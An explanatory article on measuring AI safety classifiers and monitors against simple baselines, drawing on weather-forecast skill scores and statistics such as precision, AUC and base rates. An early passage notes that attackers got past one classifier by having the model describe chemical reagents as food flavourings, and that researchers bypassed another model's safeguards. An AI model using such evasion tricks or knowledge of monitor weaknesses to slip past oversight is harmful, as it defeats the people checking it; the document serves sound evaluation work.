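# Reporting the Added Value of AI Safety Classifiers over Simple Baselines

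## Safety classifiers, forecasts and the idea of skill

A safety classifier, or monitor, is a program that scores an AI system's inputs, outputs or actions for harm, or flags them as harmful. Developers run them alongside chatbots and coding assistants, where a flag may block a reply, hand the request to a weaker model or alert a human reviewer. Whether a classifier is worth running depends on how much better it does than a simple rule would on the same cases, such as blocking nothing or blocking every message that contains a suspicious word. Weather forecasters faced the same problem in the 1880s, and the vocabulary they developed for it, especially the notion of skill, applies to safety classifiers with few changes.

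### What safety classifiers do

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a typical deployment. Claude Fable 5 is a general-use language model built on the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which Anthropic reserves for selected partners because it can find and exploit software flaws. Smaller AI systems monitor each exchange with Fable 5. When one detects a potentially harmful cybersecurity task, it blocks the response, and the request goes to a less capable model.

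These classifiers sometimes miss harmful requests and sometimes flag harmless ones. Anthropic deliberately set them to flag many requests that are probably benign so that fewer harmful ones would get through. After researchers at Amazon bypassed the safeguards, the company trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but flags more harmless coding and debugging requests. The 99% figure covers only one type of harmful case, and a rule that blocked every request would have reached 100%. By contrast, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced a change that cut the number of biology-related requests diverted to a weaker model by about 85% in testing.

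Most current classifiers follow one of three designs:

- **Fine-tuned text models.** Developers take an existing language model and train it further on labelled examples of harmful and harmless text. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, fine-tuned Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, to read a user's prompt and the model's reply together. Their earlier classifier had read replies in isolation, and attackers got past it by having the model refer to chemical reagents as food flavourings.
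- **Prompted language models.** Here nobody trains anything. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, appended each user request to a fixed set of instructions, sent the whole to a Gemini model and read a verdict off its answer. The drawback is expense: if the judging model is as large as the one it watches, running costs may double.
- **Probes.** A probe is a small classifier trained on the internal activations of a language model, meaning the numbers that the model computes for each word or word fragment as it processes text. The simplest version multiplies these numbers by learned weights, adds them up and averages the result over the text, which gives a single score. Since the model computes its activations anyway, the extra cost is tiny.

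Kramár and colleagues found that, on prompts seeking help with cyberattacks, their best probes performed about as well as prompted Gemini models at less than one ten-thousandth of the cost. Probes trained on short prompts tended to fail on long ones until the researchers changed the probes' design.

Developers often combine the designs in a cascade. In the Gemini work, the probe classifies the clear cases and a language model classifies the uncertain ones, about 8% of the total in one configuration. That combination had a lower error rate than either one alone, though with wide error bars. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a similar cascade, in which a probe screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a combination of a probe and a fine-tuned model. During a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, this system refused 0.05% of harmless queries.

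A classifier's performance is hard to predict from its design alone. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) tested two detectors of malicious prompts, ProtectAI Guard v2 and Deepset v2, both fine-tuned from the same small text model. ProtectAI's detector flagged only 4.2% of harmless prompts but caught none of the plainly harmful requests. Deepset's caught 99.8% of the attacks but also flagged 82.4% of the harmless prompts. ProtectAI's false alarm rate and Deepset's detection rate would each look excellent if reported alone.

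### Thresholds and the four counts

Fine-tuned models and probes usually produce a score, and the classifier flags any case that scores above a threshold chosen by the operator. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful cases but also flags more harmless ones. Cunningham and colleagues, for example, set the threshold of their Haiku 4.5 classifier to flag 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot exchanges.

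Once the threshold is fixed, every case falls into one of four groups. A hit is a harmful case that the classifier flags, and a miss is a harmful case that it lets through. A false alarm is a harmless case that it flags, and a correct rejection is a harmless case that it lets through. All the usual rates are ratios of these four counts.

The AUC, or "area under the curve", is a common measure that doesn't depend on a fixed threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. The curve, called the ROC curve, plots the share of harmful cases caught against the share of harmless cases flagged as the threshold moves. Scores unrelated to harm give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. An operator cannot tell from the AUC how many harmless requests the classifier will flag at the threshold in use.

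### The Finley affair

The best-known lesson in how to read the four counts comes from tornado forecasting. John P. Finley was a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, which then ran the national weather service. According to Geelhart's *John P. Finley's Rules for Tornado Forecasting*, Finley began working on tornadoes in 1882, when he took charge of investigating them and developing ways to forecast them.

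Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, reconstructs what followed. From March to May 1884 Finley issued forecasts twice a day for 18 districts in the central and eastern United States. Each forecast described conditions in one district as favourable or unfavourable for tornadoes, usually for the next eight hours. He counted a "favourable" forecast as correct only if a funnel cloud passed clearly within the district during that period, and an "unfavourable" one as correct if none appeared. In July he published the results in the *American Meteorological Journal*. Pooled over the three months, they look like this:

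| | Tornado observed | No tornado observed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tornado forecast** | 28 (hits) | 72 (false alarms) | 100 |
| **No tornado forecast** | 23 (misses) | 2,680 (correct rejections) | 2,703 |
| **Total** | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley's measure was the percentage of correct forecasts. Hits and correct rejections together make 2,708 out of 2,803, or 96.6%.

Within two months, the geologist Grove Karl Gilbert replied in *Finley's Tornado Predictions* that a person who forecast "no tornado" every time would have been right on 2,752 of 2,803 occasions, or 98.2%. Halbert (2021), in *Library Series*, reprints the key passage. Gilbert credited Finley with progress but thought he was wrong to treat forecasts of a rare event and forecasts of its absence as equally difficult. Anyone could match or beat Finley's percentages "without any study of the meteorological record".

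The same table yields the rates that evaluators of safety classifiers use, with "harmful" in place of "tornado":

| Rate | Definition | Finley's forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Share of all cases that are harmful | 51 / 2,803 = 1.8% |
| Detection rate | Share of harmful cases flagged | 28 / 51 = 54.9% |
| False alarm rate | Share of harmless cases flagged | 72 / 2,752 = 2.6% |
| Precision | Share of flagged cases that are harmful | 28 / 100 = 28% |
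| Accuracy | Share of all cases classified correctly | 2,708 / 2,803 = 96.6% |

The false alarm rate is easily confused with the false alarm *ratio*, which meteorologists also use. The ratio is the share of warnings that turn out to be false. Finley issued 100 warnings and 72 were false, so his ratio is 72%. His false alarm *rate* divides the same 72 false warnings by the 2,752 occasions without a tornado, which gives 2.6%. When the event is rare, a classifier can have a very low false alarm rate even though most of its flags are wrong.

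### The skill score

Gilbert used the word "skill" for the part of a forecaster's success that chance does not explain. In present usage, according to Murphy, skill is accuracy relative to some standard of reference. *Forecast verification*, an online guide by a working group of meteorologists, gives the general formula:

skill score = (score − baseline score) / (perfect score − baseline score)

The numerator is the improvement over the baseline, and the denominator is the improvement that a perfect forecast would bring. When the score is accuracy, the formula reduces to a comparison of errors: one minus the forecaster's errors divided by the baseline's errors. Finley made 72 + 23 = 95 errors. The rule "never a tornado" makes 51, one for each tornado that occurred. His skill score against that rule is therefore

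1 − 95/51 = −0.86

A skill score of 1 means a perfect forecast, and 0 means no improvement over the baseline. A score of 0.4 means the forecaster has closed 40% of the gap between the baseline and perfection. A negative score means the forecaster did worse than the baseline, and many skill scores have no lower limit. A forecaster who had predicted a tornado every time would have made 2,752 errors, for a skill score of about −53.

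Finley did better than the constant rule in his eight-hour forecasts for May, which Murphy lists separately. He gave 10 warnings, of which 8 were right, and missed 6 tornadoes. He therefore made 8 errors, against 14 for the constant rule, which gives a skill score of 0.43. This is weak evidence of skill, because it comes from the best of four groups of forecasts and rests on 14 tornadoes. *Forecast verification* warns that skill scores can be unstable in small samples.

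The result also depends on the baseline. Meteorologists mostly use two, climatology and persistence. A climatology forecast always gives the long-run frequency of the event, here a 1.8% chance of a tornado in every district and period. As a yes-or-no forecast, this becomes "never a tornado". A persistence forecast predicts that the next case will be like the last one, so after a dry day it predicts another. In 1889, soon after Finley's paper, the meteorologist H. H. Clayton argued that forecasts begin to have value only where they are right more often than a statement of well-known facts about the local climate.

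### What Finley's forecasts were worth

*Use of the "Odds Ratio" for Diagnosing Forecast Skill* (Stephenson, 2000) shows that Finley's tornado warnings were worth issuing despite his score of −0.86. If he had issued his 100 warnings at random over the 2,803 occasions, he could have expected about 2 hits, but he had 28. A tornado followed 28% of his warnings and fewer than 1% of his "no tornado" forecasts, a difference far too large to attribute to luck. The table may even understate his success. Finley complained that about 800 reporting stations were too few to cover the territory, and a correct warning would have been counted as a false alarm if nobody reported the tornado.

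Percent correct was thus misleading in both directions. The score of 96.6% made Finley's forecasts look nearly flawless on its own and worse than useless beside 98.2%. The measure counts a missed tornado and a false warning as equal errors, so a warning that is more likely to be wrong than right lowers the expected score, however much information it carries. Withdrawing all 100 of Finley's warnings would have removed 72 false alarms and added 28 misses, cutting the errors from 95 to 51. Stephenson calculated that discarding about half of the warnings by coin toss would have reduced the hits from 28 to 14 but raised the percentage correct to 97.4%.

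A skill score keeps any flaw in how its underlying measure counts results, so subtracting a baseline does not fix a score of this kind. The mathematician M. H. Doolittle complained in 1888 that correcting such percentages for chance only made it harder to see that they were worthless. By then he, Gilbert and the philosopher C. S. Peirce had each proposed a different score for Finley's table, and meteorologists still use all of them, mostly under later names. CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a teaching page from Australian weather researchers, calculates nine standard scores for the same 2,803 forecasts.

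Finley's case also shows why meteorologists distinguish accuracy, skill and value. Accuracy is how closely forecasts match events. Skill is the gain in accuracy over a baseline. Value is how much a user benefits from acting on the forecast instead of on the best rule that ignores it. *Forecast verification* gives the example of forecasting clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season, which is highly accurate but has little value because everyone expects clear skies there anyway. Skill does not guarantee value either. Finley's warnings were wrong 72 times in 100, and whether they were worth heeding depended on how much a false warning and a missed tornado would each have harmed the recipient.

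## Why high accuracy figures can mislead

Finley could reach 96.6% accuracy because tornadoes occurred on fewer than 2% of the occasions he forecast. Harmful requests may make up an even smaller share of an AI system's live traffic, but most test sets for safety classifiers contain a much higher proportion of them. A correct score on such a test can therefore be a poor guide to how the classifier will perform in use.

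### One million interactions

Suppose a developer tests a monitor on 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless interactions. The monitor flags 990 of the harmful ones (a 99% detection rate) and 10 of the harmless ones (a 1% false alarm rate), so 1,980 of its 2,000 decisions are correct and its accuracy is 99%. A rule that never flagged anything would be 50% accurate on this test.

The developer then runs the monitor on one million interactions, of which 1,000 are harmful. The base rate is now 0.1%. With the same detection and false alarm rates, the counts are:

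| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 990 (hits) | 9,990 (false alarms) | 10,980 |
| **Not flagged** | 10 (misses) | 989,010 (correct rejections) | 989,020 |
| **Total** | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

Accuracy is still 99%, since 990,000 decisions are correct. But never flagging now scores 99.9%. The monitor makes 10,000 errors and the constant rule makes 1,000, so the skill score of the accuracy figure is

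1 − 10,000/1,000 = −9

On the balanced test the same calculation gives 1 − 20/1,000 = 0.98.

Precision falls from 99% on the balanced test to 9% (990 of 10,980 flags). A reviewer who opens every flagged conversation will find about ten harmless ones for each harmful one. The flags are still informative, as Finley's warnings were, because a flagged conversation is 90 times as likely to be harmful as a random one.

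Accuracy counts misses and false alarms equally, so a classifier is more accurate than a rule that never flags anything only if more than half of its flags are correct. For this monitor, the two are equally accurate at a base rate of 1%.

### The base-rate argument in computer security

Axelsson (2000) made an early version of this argument for computer security in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. Intrusion detection systems search a network's activity logs for signs of a break-in. Axelsson imagined a small site that produces a million log records a day and has two attempted break-ins a day. Each attempt leaves traces in ten records, so the base rate is 2 in 100,000.

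At that base rate, even a detector that catches every intrusion needs a false alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. If the false alarm rate rises to 1 in 1,000, precision drops to about 2%. The detection rate matters much less. Lowering it from 100% to 70%, with false alarms still at 1 in 100,000, only cuts precision from 66% to 58%. Axelsson concluded that false alarms were the limiting factor. He argued that evaluators should compare the number of false alarms with the number of intrusions they expect to detect, rather than with the number of harmless events.

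He assumed the frequencies rather than measuring them, and he knew of no experiments on how many false alarms security staff would tolerate. Studies of operators in power stations and factories suggested that most would stop trusting an alarm well before half its warnings were false. Several of the detectors whose published results he reviewed had false alarm rates 10 to 1,000 times higher than the maximum in his scenario.

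### Which figures change with the base rate

If *b* is the base rate, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false alarm rate, then

precision = *bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

The table applies this formula to the 99%/1% monitor. It also gives the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and detection rate, which equals 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses).

| Base rate | Accuracy | Accuracy of never flagging | Skill of accuracy | Precision | F1 | F1 of flagging everything |
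|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99% | 50% | 0.98 | 99% | 0.99 | 0.67 |
| 10% | 99% | 90% | 0.90 | 92% | 0.95 | 0.18 |
| 1% | 99% | 99% | 0 | 50% | 0.66 | 0.02 |
| 0.1% | 99% | 99.9% | −9 | 9% | 0.17 | 0.002 |
| 0.01% | 99% | 99.99% | −99 | 1% | 0.02 | 0.0002 |

Overall accuracy stays constant here only because the monitor is equally accurate on harmful and harmless cases. If it were more accurate on one than the other, overall accuracy would also change with the base rate.

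*Bielik Guard* (2026) compared several safety classifiers on 3,000 random prompts from Polish users of language models. Llama Guard 3 1B, a small classifier from Meta, flagged 17.9% of the prompts, and 16.5% of the prompts were false alarms. Its precision, the share of its flags that were correct, was therefore only about 8%. Bielik Guard flagged 2.83% of the prompts, with false alarms on 0.63%, for a precision of about 78%. Annotators read only the prompts that a classifier had flagged, so the share of harmful prompts each classifier caught is unknown. A classifier can also achieve high precision by flagging very little.

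*CHILLGuard* (2026) gives the usual reason for preferring F1, that accuracy can mislead on imbalanced safety datasets. F1 ignores correct rejections, so unlike accuracy, it is 0 for a classifier that never flags anything. But F1 still depends on the base rate of harmful cases, *b*, and a classifier that flags everything can score well. Its F1 is 2*b*/(1 + *b*), which is 0.67 on a balanced test and higher where harmful cases are the majority.

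In *Baszta*, Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026) compared their Polish classifier with Bielik Guard on a set of adversarial prompts, 97% of which were labelled "crime". Their classifier had a small but statistically significant lead in micro F1, which pools the counts from all harm categories. They then calculated that flagging only "crime" on every prompt would score 0.910, and concluded that micro F1 did not distinguish either system from this trivial rule.

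Detection rate, false alarm rate and AUC don't depend on the base rate, since their definitions don't involve the ratio of harmful to harmless cases. They can still change in deployment if the harmless requests there differ in kind from those in the test.

The **detection rate at a fixed false alarm rate** is equally stable, but its usefulness depends on the false alarm rate chosen. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) reports detection at a 5% false alarm rate. In the one-million example, that means 49,950 false alarms. Even a classifier that caught all 1,000 harmful interactions would have a precision of 2%. For half of its flags to be correct, the false alarm rate would have to be about 0.1%.

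### Two classifiers with the same AUC

Two classifiers can have the same AUC and perform very differently at a 0.1% false alarm rate. Consider these two:

- **Classifier A** gives 90% of harmful cases higher scores than any harmless case. It cannot distinguish the other 10% from harmless cases at all. Its AUC is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95.
- **Classifier B** gives every harmful case a higher score than 90% of the harmless cases. It cannot distinguish harmful cases from the remaining 10%, which might be chemistry homework or security research. Its AUC is also 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95.

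| False alarm rate | Detection rate of A | Detection rate of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 90% | 1% |
| 1% | 90% | 10% |
| 10% | 91% | 100% |

On the million interactions, a 0.1% false alarm rate produces 999 false alarms. At that rate, A catches 900 of the 1,000 harmful interactions and B catches 10. However, an operator who could accept false alarms on 10% of harmless traffic would choose B.

Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024), in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, simulated a similar pair of classifiers that the full AUC did not distinguish. They recommend a partial AUC, which measures the area under the curve only up to a chosen false alarm rate. They used a limit of 10%, but monitoring for rare harms would need a much lower one.

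A classifier with a high AUC can still be less accurate than a baseline that never flags anything. In *HoloAegis*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested a lightweight classifier on ToxicChat, a collection of real chatbot prompts, and measured an AUC of 0.955. To catch 90% of the toxic prompts, the classifier had to flag 10.8% of the harmless ones. If 7.5% of prompts are toxic, which the researchers describe as the natural share, its precision is about 40% and its accuracy is about 89%, compared with 92.5% accuracy for never flagging.

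The AUC is also unstable when a test contains few harmful cases. In *An Insight on Evaluation Metrics Under the Imbalanced Case of Anomaly Detection*, Hermary, Mejri and Aouada (2026) scored random predictions 100 times at each of many base rates. The average AUC stayed near 0.5, but under strong imbalance some individual runs reached about 0.75 by chance.

### The dispute over precision-recall curves

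When positive cases are rare, many researchers replace the AUC with the area under the precision-recall curve, or AUPRC. This curve plots precision against the detection rate as the threshold changes. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, argued for this using two sets of 20 examples. In both sets, a classifier had a detection rate of 60% and a false alarm rate of 40%. Its precision was 60% when half of the examples were positive but 33% when a quarter were. A ROC curve would look the same for both sets. Mihelich, Castagnos and Dognin (2024), in *Interplay of ROC and Precision-Recall AUCs*, derived the highest and lowest AUPRC possible for a given AUC and showed that a high AUC does not guarantee a high AUPRC on imbalanced data.

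This advice is still common. *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026), a guide to choosing measures, repeats it, and *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) applies it to five safety classifiers on data that are 3.7% harmful.

McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, reject the idea that imbalance by itself makes AUPRC the better measure. They rewrote both areas as averages over thresholds, with one threshold set at the score of each harmful case:

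AUC = 1 − average of *f*

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − *b*) × average of (*f* / share of all cases flagged)

AUPRC divides by the share of cases flagged, so it gives more weight to false alarms at high thresholds, where the classifier flags few cases. Correcting a ranking error near the top of the list therefore raises AUPRC more than correcting one near the bottom, while either correction raises the AUC by the same amount. The better metric depends on how people will use the classifier. McDermott and colleagues recommend AUPRC where false alarms are the more serious error, and AUC where misses are more serious or the use is not yet known. They also found that AUPRC can favour improvements for groups with a higher base rate over improvements for other groups. They searched more than 1.5 million papers and found 424 that claimed AUPRC is generally better when classes are imbalanced, 167 of them without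 citing a source.

Richardson and colleagues object that AUPRC depends on the make-up of the test set as well as the quality of the classifier. In their simulations, a classifier's AUC stayed constant as the share of positives fell from 50% to 1%, but its AUPRC changed drastically. A random classifier's AUPRC equals the share of positives, but subtracting that share from the classifier's AUPRC, or dividing by it, did not remove the effect.

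Classifiers A and B lend some support to each side. At a base rate of 0.1%, their AUPRCs are about 0.90 and 0.01, a difference that AUC does not show. On a balanced test set, their AUPRCs are 0.97 and 0.91, so most of the difference disappears. Switching to AUPRC therefore helps little unless the test set also has a realistic base rate. *Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification* (2026) rejects both AUC and AUPRC for users who must limit false detections, and instead measures detection subject to a cap on the share of flags that are false. This is closer to what the operator of a monitor with a known review budget needs to know.

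### What common test sets contain

The harmful share of published test sets ranges from a few per cent to almost all. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) merged nine safety datasets, including ToxicChat, into GuardZoo, a benchmark of 32,460 samples balanced between safe and unsafe. ToxicChat is less than 7% unsafe, according to *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026). *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification* (2026) gives the unsafe shares of two sets that include images, UnsafeBench and HoliSafe-Bench. *MultiTurnPSB* (2026), a study of medical chatbots, tested its classifiers on 464 harmful prompts and 100 harmless ones.

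| Test set | Share harmful | Accuracy of the better constant rule | F1 of flagging everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| *MultiTurnPSB* classifier test | 82% | 82% | 0.90 |
| GuardZoo | about 50% | about 50% | 0.67 |
| HoliSafe-Bench | 43.0% | 57.0% | 0.60 |
| UnsafeBench | 38.1% | 61.9% | 0.55 |
| ToxicChat | under 7% | over 93% | under 0.14 |
| *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* | 3.7% | 96.3% | 0.07 |

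Measuring the detection rate takes far less labeling with a balanced test set than with random interactions. At a base rate of 0.1%, a developer would have to label about a million random interactions to find 1,000 harmful ones. The precision formula can convert the results from a balanced set to any base rate. Evaluators can also give harmful cases less weight, as *Prompt-Induced Score Variance* did to simulate unsafe shares of 25%, 10% and 5%.

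The conversion fails if a test contains few harmless cases or none. In the *MultiTurnPSB* test, a classifier built on Claude Sonnet had an accuracy of 93.3% although it flagged 16% of the harmless prompts, which made up less than a fifth of the test. On the million interactions, a 16% false alarm rate would mean 159,840 false alarms. A sample of 100 harmless prompts is also too small to measure a low false alarm rate, because a classifier that flags none of them could plausibly still have a true rate as high as 3%. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (Kezins, Ekka and colleagues, 2026), a study of three guardrail classifiers, likewise used only 100 harmless records, against 10,000 harmful ones.

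Some test sets contain only harmful cases, including three of the nine that *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes for a guardrail in commercial use. On such a set, accuracy equals the detection rate, and precision is 100% for any classifier that flags anything. A classifier that flags everything therefore gets a perfect score on all three measures, even though it would also flag every harmless case.

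Choosing a threshold on attacks alone can also make a classifier flag safe text. When Górski and colleagues set their thresholds on the adversarial Polish prompts, which included almost no safe text, the classifier flagged every safe input as "crime". Adding safe text made the thresholds usable but lowered the detection rate on attacks.

### TWGuard

In *TWGuard*, Chu, Wang and Huang (2026) fine-tuned Meta's Llama Guard 3 8B classifier for use in Taiwan. They tried to keep a natural base rate of unsafe prompts in their data, and 7.2% of their 18,134 prompts are unsafe. They regard this share as typical of real conversations and compare it with ToxicChat's. A classifier that never flagged anything would be 92.8% accurate on these prompts.

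Their own counts suggest the share of unsafe prompts in chatbot traffic is much lower. Nearly half of the 1,302 unsafe prompts are variants that a language model generated, and most of the others come from an internet forum. People had sent 21,012 different prompts to a Taiwanese chatbot. Automatic screening selected 930 of these for human review, and annotators judged 48 unsafe. That is 0.23% of the total, not counting any unsafe prompts the screening missed.

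Chu and colleagues set the share of unsafe prompts in the test set at 20% (133 unsafe and 532 safe), so a classifier that never flagged anything would be 80% accurate. The table compares the original Llama Guard, TWGuard and a version of TWGuard trained on equal numbers of safe and unsafe prompts. The last two columns show the test results recalculated for lower shares of unsafe prompts.

| Classifier | Hits (of 133) | False alarms (of 532) | F1 | Skill of accuracy | Precision in test | Precision at 7.2% | Precision at 0.1% |
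|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 75 | 14 | 0.676 | 0.46 | 84% | 62% | 2% |
| TWGuard | 125 | 1 | 0.965 | 0.93 | 99% | 97% | 33% |
| TWGuard, balanced training | 128 | 5 | 0.962 | 0.92 | 96% | 89% | 9% |

TWGuard clearly beats both never flagging and its base model. Its two versions have almost the same F1, yet at a base rate of 0.1%, one has more than three times the precision of the other. That difference arises because one version raised one false alarm and the other raised five, which could easily be chance. One false alarm in 532 safe prompts is compatible with a true false alarm rate anywhere from about 0.005% to 1%, which means precision at that base rate could be anywhere from 8% to 95%. Measuring the false alarm rate to within about a fifth of its value would take some 53,000 safe prompts, enough to produce roughly 100 false alarms.

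## Choosing the baseline

A skill score can change greatly with the baseline. TWGuard made 9 errors on its 665 test prompts. A classifier that never flags anything would have made 133, the original Llama Guard made 72, and the version of TWGuard with balanced training made 10. TWGuard's skill in accuracy is therefore 0.93, 0.88 or 0.10 against these baselines, respectively.

According to Murphy (1992), in *Climatology, persistence, and their linear combination as standards of reference*, meteorologists generally agree that the baseline should be the naive method that produces the most accurate forecasts. More than 30 years earlier, researchers had worked out the conditions under which climatology or persistence is more accurate, and had shown that a weighted mix of the two is more accurate than either one alone. Murphy was surprised that these results had so little effect on how meteorologists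 evaluated forecasts.

### When persistence beats climatology

Take a series such as a city's daily temperature, with each value expressed as a departure from the long-run average and scaled so that the variance is 1. Let *x* be the value to forecast, *y* the latest observation and *r* the correlation between them. The expected squared errors are:

- **Climatology** forecasts the average, which is 0. Its error is the average of *x*², which is 1.
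- **Persistence** forecasts *y*. Its error is the average of (*x* − *y*)², which is 1 + 1 − 2*r*, or 2(1 − *r*).
- **A mix** gives weight *w* to the latest observation and 1 − *w* to the long-run average, so it forecasts *wy*. Its error is 1 − 2*wr* + *w*², which is smallest when *w* = *r*. The best mix therefore has an error of 1 − *r*².

Persistence beats climatology only if 2(1 − *r*) is less than 1, so *r* must exceed 0.5. If *r* is 0, the error of persistence is twice that of climatology, because the latest observation adds its own variation to the forecast but no information. The best mix of the two beats both whenever *r* lies between 0 and 1.

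| Correlation *r* | Error of climatology | Error of persistence | Error of best mix | Skill of the mix against the better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 1.4 | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.36 | 0.10 |
| 0.95 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.0975 | 0.03 |

Suppose *r* is 0.8 and a forecaster's mean squared error is 0.30. Her skill is 0.70 against climatology, 0.25 against persistence and 0.17 against the best mix. Using the mix as the baseline matters most when *r* is near 0.5, because a forecaster who merely reproduced the mix would then appear to have a skill of 0.25 against either climatology or persistence.

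The correlation usually falls as forecasts reach further ahead, so the better baseline can change with the lead time. According to *Prediction Beyond the Medium Range with an Atmosphere-Ocean Model* (2024), the root-mean-square error of persistence is smaller than that of climatology at first but ends up √2 times as large, which matches the doubling of the squared error above. The paper counts a forecast as having useful skill only if it beats both. Weather researchers also use the mix, which they call "damped persistence". *Long-Range Distillation* (2025), a study of AI weather models, fits one for each point on the map by regressing later departures from normal on the current one.

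### CLIPER models

Hurricane forecasters extended the mix to more complicated forecasts. A CLIPER model (from "climatology" and "persistence") predicts a storm's path from its current motion and the record of past storms. It is meant to give the best forecast possible without insight into the physics. The US National Hurricane Center uses a five-day version, CLIPER5, to represent a "no-skill" level of accuracy. Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026) explain in *Forecast Verification Report* that the model contains no information about the current state of the atmosphere.

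In 2025 the center's two-day forecasts of Atlantic storm positions were off by an average of 53.4 nautical miles. CLIPER5's forecasts of the same positions were off by an average of 190.6 nautical miles, so the center's skill was 72%.

Comparison with a baseline also adjusts for how hard the cases were. Many Atlantic storms strengthened rapidly in 2025, and the center's three-day forecasts of wind speed had errors 45% larger than their average over the previous five years. But the errors of Decay-SHIFOR5, the equivalent baseline for wind speed, grew by 65%, so the center's skill rose from 43% to 50% even though its forecasts became less accurate. Similarly, a safety classifier could catch a smaller share of a new set of attacks than of an old one and still show more skill, if simple rules did much worse on the new set.

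Knaff and Landsea (1997), in *An El Niño–Southern Oscillation Climatology and Persistence (CLIPER) Forecasting Scheme*, built a similar baseline for El Niño, the periodic warming of the tropical Pacific. Researchers had been crediting their models with skill if they beat persistence, the forecast that current conditions will continue. Knaff and Landsea argued that this test was too easy, and gave the example of January 1988, when the eastern Pacific was 0.75°C warmer than average, down from 2.03°C the previous September. Persistence predicted continued warmth, although the trend pointed towards cooling. A strong cold phase set in within months, so any model that predicted even a return to normal would have looked skilful.

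The ENSO-CLIPER model has 14 candidate predictors, such as the average sea temperature over the last one, three or five months and its recent trend. Each starting month has its own regression equations. An equation includes a predictor only if its correlation with the outcome is statistically significant and it raises the variance explained by at least 2.5 percentage points. If no predictor qualifies, the model forecasts the long-run average. For forecasts 9 to 11 months ahead, the model explained at most 41% of the variance in one central Pacific index, compared with 17% for persistence.

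The fallback to climatology is useful because persistence can fail badly. Lloyd-Hughes, Saunders and Rockett (2004), in *A Consolidated CLIPER Model for Improved August–September ENSO Prediction Skill*, measured the skill of forecasts of late-summer conditions for 1952 to 2002 against climatology. Four months ahead, ENSO-CLIPER had a skill of about 20%, while persistence had negative skill in three of the four ocean regions. At five months or more ahead, ENSO-CLIPER had no usable predictors and its skill was zero.

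Forecasts of the strong El Niño of 1997–98 show how much the baseline can matter. Landsea and Knaff (2000), in *How Much Skill Was There in Forecasting*, compared real-time forecasts from twelve models. Ten models beat persistence at every lead time up to eight months, but none beat ENSO-CLIPER. The US National Centers for Environmental Prediction's model, which simulates the physics of the ocean and atmosphere, had a typical error of 1.11°C at a lead of six to eight months. The error was 2.06°C for persistence and 1.06°C for ENSO-CLIPER, so the model's skill was 0.46 against persistence and −0.05 against ENSO-CLIPER. There were only seven forecasts per lead time, which is too few to rank the models reliably.

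### Baselines for safety classifiers

The table lists comparable baselines for safety classifiers, roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Baseline | Question that beating it answers | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Never flag, or always flag | Is the classifier better than treating every case alike? | The harmful share of the test cases |
| State the base rate | Do its probabilities carry information about individual cases? | A labelled sample of earlier traffic |
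| State the base rate of the user group, topic or language | Can it tell harmful from harmless cases within a group? | Labels, and the group of each case |
| Repeat the last verdict on the same account or conversation | Does it learn anything from the new message? | Verdicts in time order, linked to accounts or conversations |
| Assume the previous model's violation rate for a new model | Does a test before release predict how behaviour will change? | Rates from live use of both models |
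| Keyword list or word-count classifier | Does it respond to more than vocabulary? | A list of words, or labelled training texts |
| Small prompted model | Is a larger or specially trained classifier needed? | Written instructions and a way to run the model |
| The classifier already in use | Would replacing it help? | Both classifiers' outputs on the same cases |

Which baseline works best can vary with the traffic. If a few accounts send most of the harmful requests, repeating the last verdict may work better than a keyword list. Unlike the other baselines, which predict which cases are harmful, the previous model's violation rate predicts how often a model will misbehave. It therefore suits tests of a whole model, not classifiers that judge single messages.

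**Constant rules.** Whether never flagging or always flagging is the stronger baseline depends on how serious a miss is compared with a false alarm. Never flagging means predicting a 0% chance of harm for every case. If the score is the mean squared error of the predicted probabilities, predicting the base rate for every case is a stronger baseline. When 20% of cases are harmful, always predicting 0% gives an error of 0.20, and always predicting 20% gives an error of 0.16. When only 0.1% are harmful, predicting 0% and predicting the base rate give almost identical errors.

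**Group base rates.** A classifier may score well overall by learning that one language or topic has a higher share of harmful requests than another, without distinguishing a dangerous chemistry question from a student's homework. Comparing it with a baseline that predicts each group's base rate gives it no credit for that knowledge. This matters most when evaluators pool datasets with very different shares of harmful requests.

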